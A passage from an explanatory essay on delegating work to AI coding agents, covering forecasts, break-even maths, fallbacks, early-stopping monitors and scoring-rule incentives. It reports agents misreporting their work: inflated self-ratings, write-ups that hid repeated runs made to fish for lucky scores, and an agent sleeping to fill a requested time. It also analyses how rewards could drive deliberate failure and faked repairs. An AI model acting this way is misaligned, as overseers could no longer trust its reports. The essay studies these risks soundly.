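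However, she would still have had to tell her customer something. If the agent won't forecast, she has to, and without a log her best guide may be how long such bugs take a person. Recent models can at least distinguish long jobs from short ones across a mixed set of tasks, and she loses that information if the agent gives no forecast. She loses much less if she has a good log, because she may well forecast better from it than the agent would.

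The ban also covered only time estimates. An agent that followed it could still have given a probability of success or a likely cost, which may matter more to a principal with no deadline.

A principal can often get what she needs without asking the agent to predict its own speed. The agent can report that similar repairs took 8 to 50 minutes and let her make the forecast. It can also promise a stopping time. If it says "I'll stop at 2.20 and tell you what works," it is making a promise about its conduct, and the engineer knows when she can decide whether to call her colleague. That may be more useful to her than a better estimate of when the agent will finish.

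If the agent has neither a record nor a way to keep time, it should say "I don't know how long this will take". That is more helpful than refusing to discuss time, because the user then knows not to schedule a release yet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) includes general rules on uncertainty. It lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage when a model understands a task but makes mistakes carrying it out. If a model can't follow an instruction, it should say so. The document also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

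By that ranking, silence is better than a confident but wrong "20 minutes" and worse than a cautious estimate that turns out right. The ranking is harder to apply to a probability, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong.

OpenAI's rules for agents that work on their own come closer to requiring promises about conduct. An agent should agree on limits with the user, such as how much it may spend and when it must pause for approval. The limits must include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews its permission. An agent that follows these rules would give the engineer her $20 limit and her stopping time even if its forecast were useless.

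Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Its examples of good professional conduct include doing what you say you'll do and being honest about what you did, how confident you are and any mistakes you made. The constitution thus treats keeping your word and being calibrated as separate duties, and an agent can fail at either one alone. For example, an agent might keep every promise about testing and still forecast a 99% chance of success on jobs it usually fails.

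These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully do so. The broad wording also permits poor forecasts. A model could comply with a request to express uncertainty by adding "this may not work" to every message, which would give the engineer no information about her bug.

The instructions for coding agents are more specific. A section of *Doing Tasks* that applies only to Anthropic employees tells Claude to check that its work runs before reporting it complete, to say so if it skipped a check, and not to hedge results it has confirmed. These rules would help the engineer. If the card tests have passed, "the card tests passed" is more useful to her than "this should hopefully work now", and the agent can limit its doubts to what it hasn't tested.

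The June list from Piebald also describes an instruction for agents in unsupervised sessions to finish promised work before ending their turn. With such an instruction, the wording of a forecast could affect the agent as well as the engineer. An agent that has written "I'll have this fixed" may treat the fix as promised work and keep spending money on a hopeless repair. If it has written "I estimate a 50% chance" and "I will stop at $20", it can keep its promise by stopping at $20.

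## Deciding whether and how to delegate

Once the engineer has a corrected probability, she still has to decide whether it is high enough. A 35% chance of success can justify delegating a job when failure would do little harm, and a 90% chance can be too low when failure would be a disaster.

### The break-even chance of success

Let V be what a working fix is worth to the engineer, L what she loses if the fix fails, and C the cost of trying, which she pays either way. If the chance of success is p, delegating the job is worth on average

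pV − (1 − p)L − C

This is positive when

p > (C + L) / (V + L)

Suppose a fix is worth $100 to a user, a failure costs her $60 because she releases a broken page, and each attempt costs $10. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70/160, or about 44%. If the agent states a 73% chance, delegating appears to gain her $46.80 on average. If it actually fixes 35% of such bugs, she loses an average of $14 per attempt. In the SWE-bench Pro study, GPT-5.2 Codex showed a gap of this size between predicted and actual success when it reviewed its own finished patches.

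The formula compares delegating with leaving the bug alone. If she has another option worth A, such as giving the bug to her colleague, the threshold rises to (C + L + A)/(V + L). If A is $20, the threshold is 56%.

Now suppose she spends $8 on testing each repair with a foreign card before she releases it. A failed repair never reaches a customer, so it costs her only $5 for the delay. At a 35% chance of success, the job is worth

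0.35 × 100 − 0.65 × 5 − 10 − 8 = $13.75

The check turns an expected loss of $14 into an expected gain of almost $14, even though the agent is no more likely to succeed. It also lowers the threshold for delegating to a 22% chance of success. If the agent's 73% estimate is right, the check still raises the job's expected value, from $46.80 to $53.65. She can therefore delegate the job and check the result without deciding whether to believe the agent or its record.

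A better forecast would usually help her less than the check. If she learns only that the agent's true success rate is 35%, she can avoid the $14 loss by declining every job, but she earns nothing. To earn more without the check, she needs forecasts that pick out the bugs the agent will fix. The table shows what perfectly calibrated forecasts would be worth to her, again assuming bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

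| AUROC of the forecasts | Average value per job offered, without the check |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 |
| 0.62 | $1.80 |
| 0.7 | $5.40 |
| 0.8 | $11.00 |
| 0.9 | $17.80 |
| 1 | $31.50 |

The forecasts GPT-5.2 Codex made before starting work had an AUROC of 0.62. They would need an AUROC of about 0.84 for the engineer to do as well by using them as she does by delegating every bug and testing the result.

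This depends on how many failed repairs the test catches. She loses the full $60 on each one it misses, so at a 35% success rate the test has to catch at least 62% of failures for the job to break even. Paying with a real foreign card might catch that many, but a review by another run of the same model might not.

### When the person who checks doesn't bear the loss

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar choice mathematically. A worker can do a task herself, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. In the basic model, partial delegation is never her best choice, so a small change in her skill at checking can abruptly change which option she chooses. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much.

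Workers can also delegate too carelessly when their estimates are accurate, because they may have less at stake than their employers. Suppose the engineer gets full credit for a fix but bears only $10 of the $60 loss from a broken release. At a 35% success rate, delegating is worth $18.50 to her without a check and $13.75 with the $8 check. She will skip the check even if her forecast improves, and the company will lose $14 per job on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward checking directly where they can observe it.

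Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 14. Working with the AI took about a third less time. From this, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The example shows how an AI's help can save time while making the results slightly worse, though one person and 38 cases are too few to show how clinicians behave in general.

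### Letting the agent turn down work

An agent could apply the threshold itself and decline jobs it expects to fail. Barkan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by offering models nine short Python jobs in a row. Models earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one, so to maximize profit, a model should have accepted any job it had more than a 50% chance of solving. The researchers drew the jobs from 271 that all the models in their original group could solve and 193 that none of them could. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable jobs, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

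After each job that a model accepted, it was told whether it had succeeded and how much it had earned so far. Its instructions included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

The models acted on their own estimates, which stayed too high. Even at the ninth job, every model's average estimate was above 50%. Some models still learned to decline more offers. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

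Sonnet 3.5 could profit from declining more jobs because it turned down the ones it was less sure about, even though it had not become better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Its forecasts contained some useful information from the start, but they were so high that it accepted jobs it should have declined. The models were also averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more jobs.

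The engineer can apply a stricter threshold herself instead of waiting for the agent to learn one. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested two thresholds on similar jobs, half of which GPT-4.1 could solve. Taking the model's estimates at face value meant accepting every job with a stated chance of success above 50%. All the jobs met that threshold, so the average profit was zero. Accepting only jobs with a stated chance above 97% earned about $0.10 per job. Accepting only the jobs the model could solve would have earned $0.50.

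Correcting for overconfidence therefore captured about a fifth of the possible profit. Capturing the rest would require forecasts that better distinguish the jobs a model will solve from those it won't. The researchers chose the 97% threshold using the actual results, so an engineer with a short log might do worse. When a model could solve nearly all the jobs or very few of them, even the best threshold did no better than accepting or declining every job, because the forecasts were too weak to improve on the base rate.

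### Choosing among several jobs

If the engineer's budget won't cover every bug that passes the threshold, she should start with the ones that offer the most expected gain per dollar. When the fixes are equally valuable and failures cost little, she can rank the bugs by their chance of success divided by their expected cost.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this by replaying recorded runs of one model on 500 repair tasks. They ranked the tasks by how often a different model had solved them, divided by the average number of tokens each task used. With a budget of two million tokens, this order solved about 167 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. Knowing the model's true success rate on every task would have raised the total only to 173, so the other model's record was almost as useful, and using it required no forecast from the agent. However, the replay used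 the model's actual average token use, which the engineer would have to estimate for a new bug.

### Deadlines and fallbacks

When the engineer has a deadline, the p in the formula should be the chance of a good result on time:

P(fixed on time) = P(fixed) × P(on time, given that it is fixed)

Based on her log of 20 similar bugs, the chance of a fix by 2.30 is 14/20 × 10/14, or 50%. With the original figures and no check, the job is worth $10 on average. If she needs the fix by 2.20, the chance falls to 7/20, or 35%, and the job loses $14 on average.

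Her colleague is the fallback. She can work out the latest moment to call on him by counting backwards:

latest start = deadline − time to hand over − time the fallback needs

For the last term, she should use a time within which he nearly always finishes, because by then she will have no other option. Suppose he usually fixes such a bug in 20 minutes, has a 90% chance of fixing it within 35, and needs five minutes to read what the agent has done. To meet a 2.30 deadline, he would have to start by 1.50, ten minutes before she gave the agent the bug, so there was no time to try the agent first. She should have had him work on the bug alongside the agent, or given the customer a later time.

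If the customer can wait until three, the latest start is 2.20. The agent has a 35% chance of finishing by then, and the colleague has a 90% chance if it doesn't:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 94%

If she waits until 2.30 instead, the agent's chance rises to 50%, but the colleague has only 25 minutes left after the handover. If that gives him a 60% chance, the total chance of success falls to 80%. Both totals may be too high, because a bug the agent fails to fix is probably harder than average for him too.

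Tying the handover to a test result is safer than tying it to the agent's opinion of its progress. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a framework in which agreements name a backup agent in advance. If the first agent fails to provide valid proof of progress by a set time, the task passes to the backup automatically. The engineer could more simply schedule a message that calls in her colleague at 2.20 unless the card tests have passed.

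### Continuing, handing over or stopping

Once the work has started, the engineer should compare what the next stretch of work will cost with what it is likely to gain. She should let the agent continue if

q × G > c

where q is the chance that the next stretch finishes the job, G is how much better off she would be with the job finished than with it abandoned, and c is the cost of that stretch. The money she has already spent is not in the formula because she can't get it back whatever she decides.

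Suppose a fix is worth $100, abandoning the bug costs her $5, and the card tests protect her from releasing a bad repair. G is then $105. The agent has spent its $20 budget and asks for another $10, which would also cover the tests. If the extra money gives the agent a 5% chance of finishing, the expected gain is $5.25, which is less than $10, so she should refuse. She should agree if the chance is 20%, because the expected gain is then $21. Both answers would be the same if the agent had already spent $200.

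However, past spending can be evidence about q. An agent that has spent $20 without getting a single card test to pass may have misunderstood the bug. The best guide to q is how many of the earlier runs still unfinished at $20 succeeded by $30. The agent's own estimate is a poor substitute, because models are often slow to predict failure. If she accepts an estimate of 20% each time the agent asks for more money, she could keep paying for a repair that will never work. A spending limit based on past runs protects her from this.

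She can use the same method to compare handing the bug to her colleague with letting the agent continue. Suppose her colleague's time would cost $50 and he has a 90% chance of fixing the bug, while the agent would cost another $8 and has a 25% chance.

| Choice | Expected gain over stopping now |
|---|---|
| The agent continues, then stops | $18.25 |
| The colleague takes over now | $44.50 |
| The agent continues, and the colleague takes over if it fails | $51.63 |

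The last option is best if there is time for both. Once the latest start time for the fallback has passed, there is no longer time for both, and she should hand over immediately.

Some of the work from a stopped run can be reused. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that stops runs it predicts will fail and passes any useful partial progress to a fresh attempt. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a 5% rate of false alarms. The monitor raises no alarm during the first 20 steps.

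Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on its own cost and on how many good runs it stops. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, show that early stopping lowers the cost of each successful repair only if

g > m + r

Here g is the share of running costs that stopping saves, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of those costs, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the monitors tested at ranking runs by risk of failure. On one set of repairs, it saved 16% of the running costs, but monitoring added 45% and it stopped 4% of the successful runs, so the cost per successful repair rose by about a third.

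Liang and colleagues trained small models to do the same job far more cheaply. On 425 repair runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, their main monitor cost $0.44 and reduced the cost per successful repair by 4.5%. The runs cost only $28.44 altogether, and the monitor saved about $1.50 while stopping three runs that would have succeeded. Saving about 50 cents for each lost repair is a bad trade for an engineer if each fix is worth $100, unless she reruns the stopped jobs. Early stopping makes more sense when runs are expensive. On a harder set of repairs, the same monitor reduced the cost per success by 24% for Luna and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it also stopped 28% of Luna's successful runs.

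Some monitors let the user choose what share of successful runs to risk losing. For example, *Doomed from the Start* describes one that can aim to keep 90% of them. By the rule above, a monitor that loses the other 10% reduces the cost per success only if it saves more than the sum of 10% of the running costs and its own cost.

In replays with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that choosing tasks well led to 17 to 49 more solved tasks than stopping runs early. Adding an early-stopping monitor to the well-chosen tasks didn't help. An engineer with a list of bugs should therefore probably put more effort into choosing which ones to delegate than into watching for signs of failure.

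### What the engineer can undo

Much of the $60 loss comes not from the bug itself but from what the engineer does because she believes the forecast. She can cancel a scheduled release, but it is harder to call back a colleague who has gone home or take back a completion time she has given a customer. If she relies on the forecast only for decisions she can reverse, and waits for the tests to pass before making the others, the loss from a failed repair might fall from $60 to $5. The threshold would then drop from 44% to 14%, assuming the tests cost her nothing extra.

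The agent can also make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records. Suppose such a mistake would cost $10,000, while the job is still worth $100 and costs $10 to try. The threshold is then about 99.1%. An engineer would need hundreds of comparable jobs to show that an agent is that reliable, so it makes more sense to prevent the mistake. She could let the agent work on a copy of the database and approve any deletion herself.

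Public guidance on agents takes a similar approach. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, tells organisations to assess an agent's risks before deploying it. The risks depend on what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how independently it works. In its summary of the Singapore framework, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that organisations should consider how much error their field can tolerate and set checkpoints for human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. It also advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

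The formula helps explain why this advice doesn't need a threshold. When L is small, a rough estimate of p is good enough, and when L is very large, no available estimate is. People don't always decide this way. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people's willingness to delegate to AI correlated more strongly with trust than with motivation, difficulty or risk. It is reasonable to trust an agent with a good record, but that trust is a poor reason to let the agent delete something without a backup.

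Tomašev and colleagues apply the same distinction when something goes wrong partway through a job. If the failed step can be reversed, the software may give it to another agent automatically. If it can't be reversed and the stakes are high, the work should stop or go to a person. They also warn against switching agents too quickly, because each switch takes time and money and a task could be passed back and forth between two agents that can barely do it.

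### Agents that rely on other agents

Large jobs may pass through several agents, and errors in their forecasts can compound. Suppose one agent diagnoses the checkout bug, a second writes the repair and a third installs it. Each states a 90% chance of doing its part, given that the earlier parts are correct, but actually succeeds 70% of the time. The stated chance that all three succeed is 0.9³, or 73%, while the actual chance is 0.7³, or 34%. An error of 20 points in each forecast becomes an error of 39 points in the combined one, so a job that looks worth delegating can lose money.

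The engineer should ask each agent how likely it is to succeed if the work it receives is correct. If the third agent has already allowed for a wrong diagnosis, multiplying its forecast by the first agent's would count that risk twice. Multiplying also assumes that each agent still has a 70% chance of success when the others have succeeded. Agents built on the same model may succeed and fail on the same bugs. The chance that all three succeed could then be as high as 70%, but they would be poor backups for one another.

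Checking each part before passing it on can help more than improving the forecasts. Suppose three agents work in a chain, and each succeeds 70% of the time on a single try. If each agent gets one more try after a failed check, and the tries are independent, each part succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 75% of the time. Without the checks, the third agent might carefully install a fix for the wrong bug.

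Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", an agent may hand on a piece of work only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent has to divide the piece further. This rule suits software better than open-ended research, where smaller pieces may be no easier to judge. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that very small jobs may not justify the effort of negotiating and checking.

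When agent A gives work to B, and B gives part of it to C, A often cannot monitor C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. The signature shows who wrote the report, but A still has to decide whether to believe it. A could log B's reports and the later outcomes, as the engineer does for her own agent, or rely on a third party to certify B's methods.

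A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using AI tools to help label the errors. In most of them, the record contained evidence that should have stopped the run, but no agent used it. Agents noticed a fault in about a third of the runs, but their responses never removed it. The engineer should therefore decide before the work begins what will happen if a check fails. For example, she could return the repair to the second agent once and call her colleague if it fails again.

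## Rewarding and penalising forecasts

The engineer might hold her agent to its forecasts, for example by paying less for late work or by switching to an agent that misses fewer deadlines. A fine has no effect on a model in the middle of a job, but a company that loses customers can change its agent's instructions, and a developer can score forecasts during training, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. This training can raise the forecasts' scores without making them more informative.

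### Why a penalty for lateness leads to padding

Suppose a company scores its agent on the time it states for each job. Every stated minute costs h, because customers prefer short times, and every minute of lateness costs b. If the agent states s minutes, its average cost is

h × s + b × (average number of minutes late)

Adding a minute to s always costs h, and it saves b only if the job is still unfinished by then. The agent should therefore keep adding minutes until its chance of being late has fallen to h/b. The best time to state is the one it meets with probability

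1 − h/b

Suppose half of all bugs like the engineer's take the agent less than 10 minutes. Suppose also that its times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a late minute costs ten times as much as a stated one, h/b is 0.1 and the agent should state a time it meets nine times in ten. On a bell curve, that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the time is

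10 × e^(0.8 × 1.28) ≈ 28 minutes

| Cost of a late minute, compared with a stated minute | Best time to state | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 4 times | 17 minutes | 75% |
| 10 times | 28 minutes | 90% |
| 100 times | 64 minutes | 99% |

In the first and last rows, the agent has the same information about the bug. If its company pays $1 for each minute the agent states and $10 for each minute it runs late, stating 10 minutes costs the company about $68.50 per job on average, and stating 28 minutes costs about $43.40.

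Padding an estimate isn't necessarily dishonest. "28 minutes" is an accurate answer to the question "How long do you need to be 90% sure of finishing?", and a lateness penalty is a reasonable way to get that answer. The estimate misleads the engineer only if she thinks it's how long the job will probably take. If the company raises the penalty without telling her, the agent's estimates will get longer and she may conclude that her bugs have become harder. She can avoid this by asking for a median estimate as well as the 90% limit.

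Padding also accumulates when several agents share a job. If three agents work one after another and each states 28 minutes, the total is 84. But all three are unlikely to be slow on the same job, so if their times are independent, the whole chain finishes within about 70 minutes nine times in ten. The engineer may then add her own margin before giving the customer a time. She would do better to collect ranges from the agents and add one margin at the end.

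### Filling the stated time

An agent that states 28 minutes for these jobs has about 16 minutes to spare on average. The penalty for lateness gives it no reason to hand over the repair early. Penalising it for finishing either early or late is worse, because that gives it a reason to wait. The agent could name a time it is sure to meet, fix the page quickly and then hold back the repair until that time. This would make its forecast perfect but leave customers unable to pay while it waited.

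Some current agents could do this well, since they are much better at meeting a given time than at forecasting how long they need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents each of their 222 tasks three times, telling them each time to work for the whole of a stated period. The longest period for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, and the agents could check a clock.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
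|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Ended earlier | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Ended later | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1× | 5.0× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It usually overran the shortest period requested and stopped well before the end of the longest. It followed requests more closely on open-ended work, such as improving a program that could always be a little better. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code made much less difference than changing the model.

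Fable ran late partly because it tended to think before checking the clock, and then counted the requested time from that first check. In one run in Codex, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A penalty for lateness would not help an agent that starts counting late, though an instruction to check the clock first might.

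Astra sometimes met the requested time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of its runs from their logs. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. These 14 made up nearly three in ten of the 49 on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 74 of the 158 runs, Astra spent the last part re-checking earlier work, which may have been useful.

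The extra time often didn't improve the result. On nearly two thirds of tasks, an agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and it scored higher on only 23% to 25%. But on one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Nobody rewarded the agents for punctuality in this test, but a two-sentence instruction was still enough to make Astra wait in some runs. Sleeping is arguably a sensible response to a request for an hour's work on a job that is already done, and it uses few tokens. But if the engineer wants her page fixed as soon as possible, she should ask the agent to report as soon as the card tests pass, and to stop at half past two if they haven't, rather than ask it to work until half past two.

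People's own predictions can change how long they take over a task, even with no reward or penalty attached. In four experiments, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010, *Finishing on time*) used anchoring, in which a starting figure pulls people's estimates towards it, to lead some participants to predict an early finish and others a late one. They then recorded when participants started or finished the work. The predictions affected completion times for tasks done in one continuous session, but not for tasks that took several sessions. Buehler and colleagues conclude that a prediction helps people to get started, and that its effect fades over a long project.

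A padded estimate might therefore slow down the engineer's colleague on a bug he could fix in one sitting, while an optimistic one might speed him up. It is unclear whether forecasts affect agents in the same way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed models when they moved the forecast and the work into separate sessions, so comparing their earlier and later results cannot show how much difference the forecast made. An engineer who wants a quick repair can ask for one without trying to get an optimistic forecast from the agent.

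### How rewarding accuracy can reward failure

A developer who wants accurate forecasts of success might use only the calibration part of Hathidara's training reward,

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the agent's forecast, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This rewards honesty only if the agent can't gain by changing the outcome, and an agent can always make sure that it fails.

Suppose it has a 60% chance of fixing a bug. If it says 60% and tries its best, it scores 0.84 when it succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, which averages

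0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76

An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of fixing a bug and then fails on purpose scores 1 every time. It has the same incentive to do this with any bug it isn't certain to fix.

The agent can also gain by changing how hard it tries. If its chance of success is q and it reports q truthfully, its average score is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 50%. An agent with a 60% chance can raise its score from 0.76 to 0.79 by trying harder and reaching 70%, but an agent with a 30% chance can raise its score from 0.79 to 0.84 by trying less and dropping to 20%. Because training usually changes a model in small steps, rewarding this score could teach an agent to work harder on easy bugs and give up sooner on hard ones.

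A separate reward for success removes the problem. Call it B. Trying honestly now earns 0.76 + 0.6B on average, which is better than the 1 for deliberate failure if

B > 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4

If the agent has a chance p of fixing a bug, the reward has to exceed 1 − p, so a bug with a 10% chance needs a reward of more than 0.9. A reward of 1 is enough for any bug the agent has some chance of fixing, and it means that any increase in the agent's chance of success also raises its score. Hathidara, for example, gave success the same weight as calibration. If the developer also deducts from the score for the tokens the agent uses, the reward has to make up for that as well. A deduction of 0.12 for an honest attempt at the 60% bug would raise the minimum reward from 0.4 to 0.6.

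The reward for success doesn't distort the forecast, because it is the same whatever the agent said beforehand. It would distort the forecast if the developer gave it only when the agent succeeded after forecasting at least a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 40% chance would lose only 0.01 of its accuracy score by saying 50%, and would become eligible for the reward. A principal who gives an extra reward when an agent keeps its "promise" of success creates the same incentive to overstate.

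There is little sign that agents already fail on purpose to make their forecasts come true. Barkan and colleagues told their coding agents that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs. An agent could have responded by forecasting 0% and abandoning the repair, but the agents tended to be overconfident instead. However, an instruction in one session is a much weaker influence than training that repeatedly rewards failing on purpose.

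### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly stated in 1956 the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. This assumption fails with a coding agent, because the agent can stop trying and the engineer can respond to a low forecast by calling in her colleague.

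*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The researchers chose a formula for the readers' response that makes three forecasts come true. If the AI forecasts 10%, 60% or 90%, that becomes the actual chance of a run.

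All three forecasts are accurate, but the score 1 − (c − Y)² is higher on average when the outcome is nearly certain. The AI scores an average of 0.91 for saying 10% or 90%, and 0.76 for saying 60%. Announcing that a run is certain raises the actual chance to about 95%, which gives the AI an even higher average of about 0.95. The AI therefore scores best by slightly overstating the danger and causing a probable bank run, even though an accurate forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe.

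Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every scoring rule that would otherwise reward only honesty sometimes favours an inaccurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, a highest-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never exactly accurate.

How inaccurate it is depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose the engineer gives a confident agent a bigger budget, so that every 10 points the agent adds to its forecast raises its actual chance of success by 2 points. Call this influence α, here 0.2. For the same accuracy score, the forecast with the highest average score satisfies

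stated chance − actual chance = α × (stated chance − 50%)

If an honest forecast would be 70%, the agent does best by saying 77%, which raises its actual chance of success to only 71%. If an honest forecast would be 30%, it does best by saying 23%, so the incentive pushes forecasts away from 50% in both directions. The agent gains only about 0.003 points by exaggerating in either case, so training might not teach it to do so. But errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in the simulations that Oesterheld and colleagues ran, some of which gave forecasts much more influence over the outcome.

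For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows the most a forecast can influence the outcome can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as she likes, but the reward for accuracy then has to vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more possible outcomes, such as "fixed", "partly fixed" and "not fixed", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

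A more practical approach is to adjust forecasts while treating the outcomes as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this adjustment can, under suitable conditions, lead to accurate forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. Fitting a curve to a log is similar, because the agent can't change results that the engineer has already recorded. In training, a developer can also have one run make the forecast and another do the work without seeing the forecast, so that the forecasting run can't fail on purpose.

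*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers forecasters who can act after giving their forecast. It identifies the proper scoring rules that never reward them for acting against the principal's interests. Under such rules, a principal with many forecasters may have to pay an amount roughly proportional to their number. For one agent, a simple example of such a rule is a sufficiently large reward for success, as long as success is all the principal wants.

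*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of forecasts that influence the outcome, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that doesn't reward manipulation. A coding agent is fairly easy to audit because it leaves a log. If the agent forecast failure and then stopped after one attempt with most of its budget unspent, the engineer has reason to suspect that the forecast affected how hard it tried.

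### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Rewarding success creates a new problem if the agent reports its own results, because it could forecast 100%, do nothing, announce that the bug is fixed and earn the highest possible score. Even without such a reward, an agent's opinion of its work can be badly wrong. In several of the program-rebuilding runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its work in the mid-90s when that work scored below 50% on hidden tests.

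Some overstatement is harder to excuse as an honest mistake. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method achieved none. Yet both agents reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 3 points above the method's true score.

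Both agents recognised in their logs that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Little in the write-ups was directly untrue, which made the omissions harder to spot. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent, but researchers had to check every result either way.

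The engineer faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent said it had a 60% chance of fixing her bug, tried honestly and failed. With a reward of 1 for success, admitting the failure earns it 0.64. Faking a repair that gets past the check earns it 1.84. If the check catches a share d of faked repairs, and the developer deducts F for each one it catches, honesty earns more on average only if

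F > 1.2 × (1 − d)/d

A check that catches 90% of fakes needs a deduction of only about 0.13. If it catches 50%, the deduction has to exceed 1.2, and if it catches 10%, 10.8. A reliable check is therefore more useful than a harsh penalty, especially since a harsh penalty does a lot of damage when it is applied to an honest mistake.

To avoid punishing honest mistakes, the developer should make the deduction only when the log shows misconduct, such as a repair written to accept one particular test card or a report of tests that the agent never ran. A repair that fails on a new card doesn't prove misconduct by itself. The engineer can prevent the agent from influencing the final test by making a payment herself with a foreign card whose details the agent hasn't seen.

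## Settling who pays when a forecast fails

Suppose the checkout page still rejects foreign cards at half past two, and the customer who expected to pay by then cancels a large order. Better training may improve the agent's next forecast, but it won't recover the lost order. Courts decided who pays for failed predictions long before AI agents existed, and in two cases they reached different results depending on what the speaker said and how carefully they said it.

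### A perfect hand and 200,000 gallons

In *Hawkins v. McGee*, decided by the Supreme Court of New Hampshire in 1929, a doctor had made both a forecast and an apparent promise about the same operation. Dr McGee proposed to replace a burn scar on George Hawkins's palm with skin from Hawkins's chest. When the family asked how long Hawkins would be in hospital, McGee said, "Three or four days, not over four". According to Hawkins, McGee also said, "I will guarantee to make the hand a hundred per cent perfect hand". Hawkins spent three months in hospital and never regained full use of the hand.

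The court treated McGee's estimate of the hospital stay as a prediction, so he owed nothing for getting it wrong, even though it was off by a factor of more than 20. The guarantee, however, could bind him. McGee argued that no reasonable person would take it literally, since everyone knows surgery is uncertain. But there was evidence that he had repeatedly asked for the chance to operate and wanted to experiment with skin grafts, so a jury could conclude that he meant the family to take it literally. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had received the wrong instructions on damages, and Hawkins settled for $1,400 and legal fees.

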